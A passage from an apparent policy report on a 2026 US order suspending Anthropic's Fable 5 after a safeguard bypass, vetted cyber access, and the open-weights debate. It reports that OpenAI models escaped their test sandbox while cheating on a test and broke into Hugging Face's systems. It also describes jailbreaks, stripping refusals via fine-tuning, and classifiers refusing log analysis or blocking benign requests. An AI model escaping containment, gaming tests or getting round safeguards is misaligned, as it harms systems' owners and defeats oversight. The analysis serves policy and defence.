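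Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He required a licence for any "foreign person", "wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

### How dangerous the bypass was

The White House adviser David Sacks gave the government's case on X the next day. He said the bypass got past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the order "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Another official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models a comparable threat, because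 none had reached the level of Mythos.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed nothing that only Mythos could do. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the weaknesses that Fable 5 had found as minor and previously known. When Anthropic later repeated the work with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same weaknesses. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

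Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders broadly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to them. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the original safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

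The evidence therefore favours Anthropic on what Amazon's researchers got from the model, but it is less useful for judging what a more determined attacker might have got. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one. The government's worry was reasonable for a model whose public release depended on its safeguards. Still, Lutnick's letter contained no evidence that this bypass was close to a universal jailbreak.

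### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is also treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick's order relied on the idea that letting a foreigner use a hosted model is an export of the model. Tech Policy Press points out that, on that reasoning, an export can take place even when the user and the model are both in the United States.

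The main objection is that the user receives an answer, not the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers what the government could be controlling. Export law fits the weights best, because they are the technology. But Anthropic's weights never leave its servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees. The government could also try to control particular answers, such as those that help with a cyberattack, since the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. To justify a ban on all foreign use on that basis, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers.

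The deemed-export rule also requires a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Commerce Department said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user is much like a cloud customer, and never sees the model's weights, design or code.

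The government's most interesting counterargument is that access gives away some of the technology if a customer can train another model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has often complained of this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that people can barely read. Giving a foreign national object code inside the United States is not a deemed export, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is good but not perfect, since Kaunismaa and colleagues needed only a few thousand answers to improve an open model in one dangerous field. They still transferred only part of the closed model's ability, not the model itself.

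In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use, but he still found the order's legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He thought Lutnick had relied on powers that Congress never designed for publicly available AI systems.

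One of the powers Lutnick cited is a regulation about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but he applied it to foreigners from every country. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter asking what the military-intelligence risk was, whether the department had followed the public notice process that the law requires for new controls, and whether other models, including open ones, had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On June 23 a company called Legion Legaltech sued. Lutnick lifted the order a week later, which left little for the lawsuit to stop.

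### What defenders lost

Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the order took the best models away from the people who find and fix software flaws, while Chinese developers and government-backed hackers would carry on. Moussouris, who also signed, said that any fix for the bypass would make the model less useful to defenders.

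Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in one version of the Firefox browser. The internet company Cloudflare tested Mythos on code from critical parts of its network. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, argued that cutting off allies would also make Americans less safe, because attackers who break into a foreign bank or supplier can move from there into American systems.

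Part of the protest is in tension with Anthropic's defence. If many weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, defenders could use those models for the same work, and losing Fable 5 did little to hinder them on that task. The stronger complaint is that the order also cut off Mythos 5's users, organisations that Anthropic had chosen because they defend important systems. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, not a problem with those users.

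Nationality was also a poor measure of danger. As written, the order allowed an American criminal to use Fable 5 but barred a British hospital's security team. Swire thinks the administration really wanted to stop everyone from using the models and used export law because it was the tool available. That fits Sacks's account, in which the administration first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it.

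Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the ban kept most engineers at American laboratories from using their own best models, since up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad. This overstates the effect, because the order applied only to Anthropic and did not cover foreign-born staff who had become citizens or permanent residents. But the employees it excluded could still have included people Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

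### The open model released the next day

On June 13 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Z.ai cited the ban on Fable 5 as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, and its shares rose 33 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*.

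Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the order. That can be true only of the timing and the sales pitch, because a model like this takes too long to train for the work to have started after the order. The order did make the model more attractive.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every user less than five hours after receiving a letter. Nobody could have done that with GLM-5.2 once people had downloaded it. This is a strong argument for keeping a dangerous model's weights private, but a hospital or bank that depends on a model may prefer a copy that the US government can't switch off.

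Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, called the restriction a "very blunt instrument" and feared it would drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. Within days of the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government released an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana also advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls. These announcements show that competitors saw an opportunity, but they don't show how many customers left Anthropic.

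### How access returned

Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 remained and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". This order makes sense if knowing who uses a model matters more than how strongly it refuses requests, since the government could name everyone on the Mythos list, while Fable 5 was for anyone with an account.

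On June 30 Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He said on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026, *Fortune*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic worked with the government to restore it to Glasswing's other members.

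Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming, and Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. The settlement therefore made the model somewhat less useful to honest users.

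Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It said it would report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. The administration could fairly count these as gains, although Anthropic had been giving officials models to test for nearly two years.

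The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon bypass would score very low for added ability. A shared scale would have given the two sides something more specific to argue about in June than whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

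### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, set out a more precise approach in *Structured Access* (2022). A developer lets people use an AI system remotely, usually through the cloud, instead of publishing it. The aim is to let people use the system's safe abilities without making its dangerous ones widely available. For this to work, the developer has to limit what users can do with the system and prevent them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to get around those limits.

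Hosting a model meets only part of that standard. A fine-tuning service lets customers modify the model, as Zhan and colleagues showed with GPT-4, and distillation is a form of reverse engineering. Shevlane's approach also doesn't say which users the developer should trust with which abilities. Vetting users before giving them access is one way to decide.

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI differed on who should have access. Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was opening its cyber tools to a much larger group, with stricter checks for stronger abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By December the two approaches had largely converged, with three levels of access in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and two in OpenAI's Daybreak.

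| Level of access | Who can apply | Main checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, and account security | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and confirming reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Evidence of professional security testing, and a statement that the organisation runs background checks | Authorised break-in tests and writing working attacks for them |
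| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | A detailed review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Identity and intended use, plus a physical security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol, for defensive work |
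| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |

Approved customers still face limits. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities at every level, and OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place even for Daybreak Red. OpenAI requires a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model. Both companies restrict customers from passing on their access. Anthropic lets an approved security firm use the model for clients if the firm gets separate permission and the clients never prompt the model.

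An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning down even an organisation with a clean record, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This gives a private company considerable discretion over who gets the best defensive tools, although it shares the decision with the US government for the program's highest level.

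Individuals have gained most from the expansion. In June only selected organisations could use Mythos 5. By December an independent researcher with a paid account could apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, and expect a decision within about two days. *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* (Liu) describes Anthropic's similar programme for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved researchers looser safeguards on Mythos 5.1.

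### How well vetting works

The best evidence that vetted access helps defenders is what they found with it, including Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities and the more than 10,000 weaknesses that Glasswing's members reported. These figures do not show how many the same teams would have found with weaker models. Mozilla had earlier found 22 security-sensitive bugs with help from Opus 4.6, but in a different version of Firefox and perhaps with less effort. Mythos probably made a large difference, but the ratio between Mozilla's two counts does not measure it.

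There is much less evidence that vetting keeps attackers out. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it rejects, how many approved users it later removes, or how often an impostor gets through. The dispute over the South Korean company shows that a provider and a government can disagree about who is trustworthy. It also shows an advantage of vetting over the June order, since Anthropic could cut off one customer without affecting the rest.

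Some of the checks would be harder to fool than others. Before granting Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence it can verify independently, such as a listing in a public registry. But it relies on the organisation's own statement for several security measures, including background checks. Defense Access requires less, and the forged documents and hired stand-ins that Lawfare describes could defeat some of its identity checks. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. The odds over repeated attempts favour the provider only if each attempt requires a new identity that is hard to get.

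No vetting can rule out that an honest applicant will later misuse the access or lose control of it, so both companies continue to monitor people after approving them. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. OpenAI requires individuals to protect their accounts with a physical key, which makes it harder for an attacker to take over an approved account.

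The controls also hinder honest users. By early December, Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. The company warns that its classifiers may still block work it has approved.

Better identity checks could also make a nationality rule easier to enforce. A passport shows a user's citizenship, which Anthropic lacked a reliable way to check in June. If the government issued a similar order, Anthropic might keep serving some verified Americans instead of shutting down completely. Some American defenders would then keep access, but foreign ones would still lose it.

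Vetted access cannot keep an ability scarce for long if open models soon acquire it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Glasswing's purpose as giving defenders time to fix weaknesses before similar models become widely available or reach attackers. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how long defenders have.

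## The July 2026 dispute over open weights

A company can vet users only while its model stays on its own servers. On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones. It planned to publish the model's weights by July 27. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as the Llama 2 model in the 2023 experiment. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the model could narrow China's gap with the United States within "weeks".

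On July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out that the administration then had no detailed safety standards for American models. News outlets also reported that the administration might ban Chinese open models. According to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, the aims were to prevent a crippling cybersecurity incident and keep the American lead.

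### The letter

On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first signatories also included Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Anthropic did not sign, but its investor Amazon is among the more than 250 names on Microsoft's later copy.

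OpenAI's decision to sign the letter was less of a reversal than it looked. Earlier that week, Axios had described OpenAI and Anthropic as allies in warning Washington about powerful open models. But OpenAI had an open model of its own, and a spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". OpenAI wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks OpenAI and Google reconsidered because news coverage had come to focus on their absence from the letter.

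Much of the letter is about business. Startups and universities can build on an open model without training one from scratch or paying top prices for every task. Several companies can compete to host the same model, and customers can keep what they have built on it. By contrast, OpenAI's fine-tuning customers will lose their tuned models in January 2027.

The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But the signatories say a ban is the wrong response, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that outsiders can examine open models for weaknesses, while a closed model can fail in ways that only its developer could detect. They also argue that depending on a few closed models would leave the country with a few points of failure.

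The signatories asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That demand is hard to reconcile with their concession. Waiting for evidence of harm makes sense when the maker can recall the product, but people all over the world may have copies of a published model by the time anyone shows that it is dangerous.

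### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the night of July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open models were potentially riskier in this respect because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them.

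Amodei proposed that the United States keep powerful chips from China and act against industrial-scale distillation. He also proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He accepted that the tests would work only if China took part, and thought it might do so for biological weapons because it has its own reasons to fear them.

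He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen some forms of competition and give customers more control. He rejected its claims that openness necessarily helps people develop safeguards and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where an attacker with a capable model might act quickly using widely available materials, while a defence could take years to produce and distribute.

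The letter and Anthropic both opposed a ban, but they disagreed about the burden of proof. The signatories wanted evidence of harm before the government restricted a model, while Amodei wanted tests before developers released one. Such tests could affect open models more even if they applied the same standard to every model. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters or offer it only to vetted users. If an open model fails, users may be able to remove any fix once the weights are published, so keeping the weights private may be the only safe option.

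In his title, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to "ban everything that makes them good". This is an exaggeration, because Amodei would leave most open models alone. But the best open models are Chinese, and two of Amodei's three measures would make Chinese models weaker. Masnick also compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet came to run on. He argues that if America restricts open models, developers elsewhere will build the next generation of software on Chinese ones. That is a good argument against a ban on American use, which would not reduce the models' availability abroad. It is weaker against a test that Chinese developers also had to pass, if they could be persuaded to take it.

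### What each side stood to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it benefits from every new model that people want to run. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large customers of Nvidia, are trying to depend on it less, which could make users of open models more important to Nvidia. Replit, which sells a programming service built on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. Microsoft rents out computing power for both open and closed models.

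OpenAI and Anthropic make their money by selling access to models that only they hold, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Free models of similar quality threaten their profits. David Sacks, the White House adviser, therefore warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies support safety rules that keep out their competitors.

These interests only partly explain the positions. A ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, yet Amodei argued against it. OpenAI also signed a letter in favour of models that undercut its own. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared government control over which models a company may offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, two weeks after the order that took Anthropic's models offline.

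### Privacy and political freedom

People who live under authoritarian governments have a different reason to want open weights. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, described a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company can read her requests, and a government can demand them or a spy steal them. A model running on her own laptop doesn't send her requests to anyone. Closed services also usually require a card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. Anyone who can reach Hugging Face can download an open model.

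Gladstein is right about privacy when the model runs on the dissident's own machine, although police could still seize the machine. But he concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need. Kimi K3 is far too large for a laptop, so most dissidents would have to rent it from a hosting company, which could also read their requests and hand them over. His argument therefore supports small open models, which Anthropic's proposal would probably exempt, much more directly than the large ones that worried Washington.

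That distinction may not last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. If this continues, some home computers could run a model with Kimi K3's general ability by mid-2027. That would give both dissidents and criminals a much better assistant.

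A ban would also hurt academic researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

### Kimi K3's abilities and refusals

The British and American government institutes that test AI published their results on Kimi K3 the day before the letter came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In the first, models tried to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert around 20 hours.

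| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for attacking browser flaws | 24 percent | 32 percent | 76 percent |
| Flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was therefore clearly the better of the two open models, but well behind the closed ones. It never gained full control through a browser flaw, which is the most serious outcome. It completed the network attack once, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven of ten runs. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for an attacker, so even a complete run is weak evidence of what a model could do against a well-defended company.

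The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The comparison is fair for a government that wants to know what the technology can do. For an ordinary criminal, however, the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The difference in how much the models would help a criminal could therefore be much smaller than the gap between 32 and 76 percent, and Kimi K3 could even be more helpful.

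Moonshot had not yet published the weights when the institutes reported this. Nobody had needed to remove Kimi K3's refusals, because they had no effect on these tasks. Other leading Chinese models gave similar results. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. When Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September, simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but SaferAI had already found much the same about GLM-5.2, and the government institutes had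 about Kimi K3, GLM-5.3's main rival.

Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reported that FAR AI tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. But both companies can still fix their models for every user.

### How far open models trail

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models in 2026 range from two to ten months. In July, AISI put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from February. In simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

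In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months. The leading open model by then, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the index's scores come from only a few tests.

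Epoch AI calculated in May that open models had trailed in general ability by four months on average since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at about three months on December 3. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

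| Published in 2026 | Ability measured | Leading open model | Gap | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | General | Several | 4 months on average | Average since January |
| July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | The open model's release |
| October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October |
| December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | December 3 |
| December | General, American models only | Ergo | 177 days | December 3 |

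Part of the difference comes from the end date. Each estimate uses a version of the same subtraction:

gap = chosen end date − date when a closed model first reached the same score

AISI measures the gap up to the day the open model came out. Raschka's main figure runs to the day of writing, so it grows daily until a better open model appears. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days. By December 3, Raschka's figure had reached 93 days, although neither model had changed.

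Lee and Barry also measured the gap up to the time of writing. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August, four to five months after the two GPT models with similar scores, although only selected security partners could use it at first (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). If the gap were measured from launch to launch, the October estimate would be close to AISI's. These estimates are therefore not good evidence that open models fell further behind in hacking between July and October.

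Open models also seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, even when the gap is measured the same way. Kimi K3, for example, came close to the best models on general tests but not on attacking browser flaws. Raschka leaves out models that the public cannot use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. His gap is therefore shorter than the one between open models and the best models that exist.

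The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on public questions, sometimes without meaning to, so private tests are probably the better guide. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that open models can look strong but generalise less well, and cited their larger gap on AISI's simulated networks. AISI was more cautious, as it had few networks to test on and could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it could not keep a long task going.

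For defenders, the most useful figure is the time between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first open one. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and in late September Fasano and colleagues wrote that similar models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 scored slightly lower on Epoch's hacking index, with 160 points to Mythos Preview's 165, but five to six months is still a reasonable estimate of defenders' head start in this case.

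A ban on Chinese models would leave Americans who want open weights with less capable models. In December, they would have had to use Ergo instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months ahead in general ability. That difference may matter little to a company sorting documents, but it would matter more to a security team facing attackers who use the Chinese model.

### Whether openness favours defenders

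An incident in July gave the letter's signatories their best example. While trying to cheat on a test, OpenAI's own models escaped their isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, closed commercial models refused to help because the material looked dangerous, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on machines it controlled.

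So closed models had carried out the attack, and an open one helped investigate it. This supports the letter's claims that closed models are not safe by default and that defenders sometimes need a model that does not refuse. It does not show that the model must be open, since vetted access could serve the same purpose if approval were quick enough, though a company under attack cannot wait days. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, said the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called that overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He said a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

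Attackers have used open models as well. Axios reported in August that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In October a team at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to write working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks exploited flaws that Firefox's developers had already fixed in their published code, but they had not yet sent the fixes to users. Defenders could reduce this danger by delivering fixes faster. But $1,000 is a low price for an attack on a major browser, and anyone with GLM-5.3's weights could try the same without a provider noticing.

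Nathan Lambert, a supporter of open models whose newsletter, Interconnects AI, had signed the letter, wrote in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open model in April. GLM-5.3 was about as capable, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. A rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some in the industry called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely kept to his view but said he was "nervous about it". He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software.

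A weakness of Lambert's comparison is that Mythos Preview's chosen users had about five months to find and fix flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. A quiet first month for GLM-5.3 may mean that this head start worked, but it cannot show what would have happened if everyone had obtained a similar model in April.

Black October is hard to interpret too, because disclosures rise when defenders find more flaws to fix as well as when attackers work harder. Lambert also points out that an attacker with a working browser exploit still has to get victims to visit a harmful page. By the end of October, hacking with AI had put defenders under heavy strain but had not brought down public infrastructure, an outcome less severe than the worst warnings.

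None of this evidence addresses Amodei's concern about biology. Software companies can send a fix to millions of machines within days, but there is no equivalent for a new virus. Whether openness favours defenders may therefore depend on the field, which is a good reason to test models field by field before release rather than apply a single rule to all open weights.

### Making safeguards last

The argument would be easier to settle if developers could publish models whose safeguards stayed in place. Ordinary refusal training is too easy to reverse, so researchers have tried other ways to protect them.

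Filtering the initial training data is the best-tested method. Models acquire most of their knowledge during this first stage, and it is difficult to remove afterwards, so a developer can leave out dangerous material to keep the model from learning it. Casper and colleagues reviewed the results in March 2026 and found them mixed. In two studies from 2025, filtering sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. The filter in one of them, by O'Brien and colleagues, needed less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI's filtering of the training data for gpt-oss appeared ineffective.

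Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering lasts best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works badly for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where the dangerous knowledge overlaps with what programmers need to protect systems. The July dispute was mostly about hacking, so filtering may do little about what worried officials most.

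Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. A related method, unlearning, is meant to remove knowledge the model already has. Since enough further training can defeat any such safeguard, the practical question is how much training that takes.

Even a high cost may protect less than it seems to, because only one group has to pay it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new design raises the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $50 to $50,000. If one group pays and 10,000 people download the result, that is $5 per download. People already share uncensored models this way. Tamper resistance would still delay the first uncensored version, which could give defenders some extra weeks, and it would protect models that nobody would spend $50,000 to uncensor.

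Amodei mentioned a third approach, modular training, which Anthropic has studied with the company AE Studio. The developer trains the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a separate part. It could then publish the model without that part and keep the full version for vetted users. This would suit both sides of the July argument, since the public would get open weights and the most dangerous abilities would stay behind an API. But it depends on a clean separation, which is again hardest for hacking because so much of the knowledge is ordinary programming. Amodei described the work only as promising.

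Current defences are weak in practice as well as in theory. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this with little effort. These results partly reflect how little some developers have tried. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so the model's lack of refusals does not show what a determined developer could achieve. AISI thinks that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

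### Old models and harmful examples

The July dispute was about the most capable open models, but an attacker who wants training data for a closed model's fine-tuning service does not need one of those. In 2023, training data generated by Llama 2, a much weaker model than GPT-4, was enough to remove most of GPT-4's refusals. Whether the best open models are three months or seven months behind closed ones therefore makes almost no difference to this attack.

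The gap matters a great deal for direct misuse, in which the attacker simply asks the open model for help. It also affects how much the attacker gains from the longer route through a closed model:

gain = quality of the altered closed model's answers − quality of the best open model's answers

When the open model is only a little worse than the closed one, the attacker gains little and still has to risk the provider's screening. Epoch AI's figures suggest that this is now the usual situation. It found that the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5 is the most advanced OpenAI model that Microsoft's approved customers can fine-tune. The best open models were thus probably close to GPT-5 in general ability by the spring, and an attacker could download one without anyone's approval. The attack would become attractive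 again if a company let the public fine-tune its newest models, or in a field where closed models kept a long lead.

A better open model could also write better harmful examples on difficult subjects. This may matter because a weak teacher can lower a strong model's accuracy, as the research on GPT-3.5 Turbo and mathematics found. But someone whose open model answers difficult questions well has less need to train another model.

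None of the measures debated in July would do much to stop the production of harmful examples. A ban on American companies' use of Kimi K3 would not affect Llama 2 or the thousands of uncensored models already available. Mandatory tests would apply to new and highly capable models, but an attacker can use an old, mediocre one. Tamper-resistant designs protect only the models that have them. Data filtering can keep a model from learning biology, but Casper and colleagues' review suggests that it does not reliably prevent the model from complying with harmful requests. Training on examples of such compliance removed GPT-4's refusals. Providers can still prevent this attack at their own fine-tuning services by screening and by choosing which models to offer and to whom.

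## Laws and proposals on publishing weights

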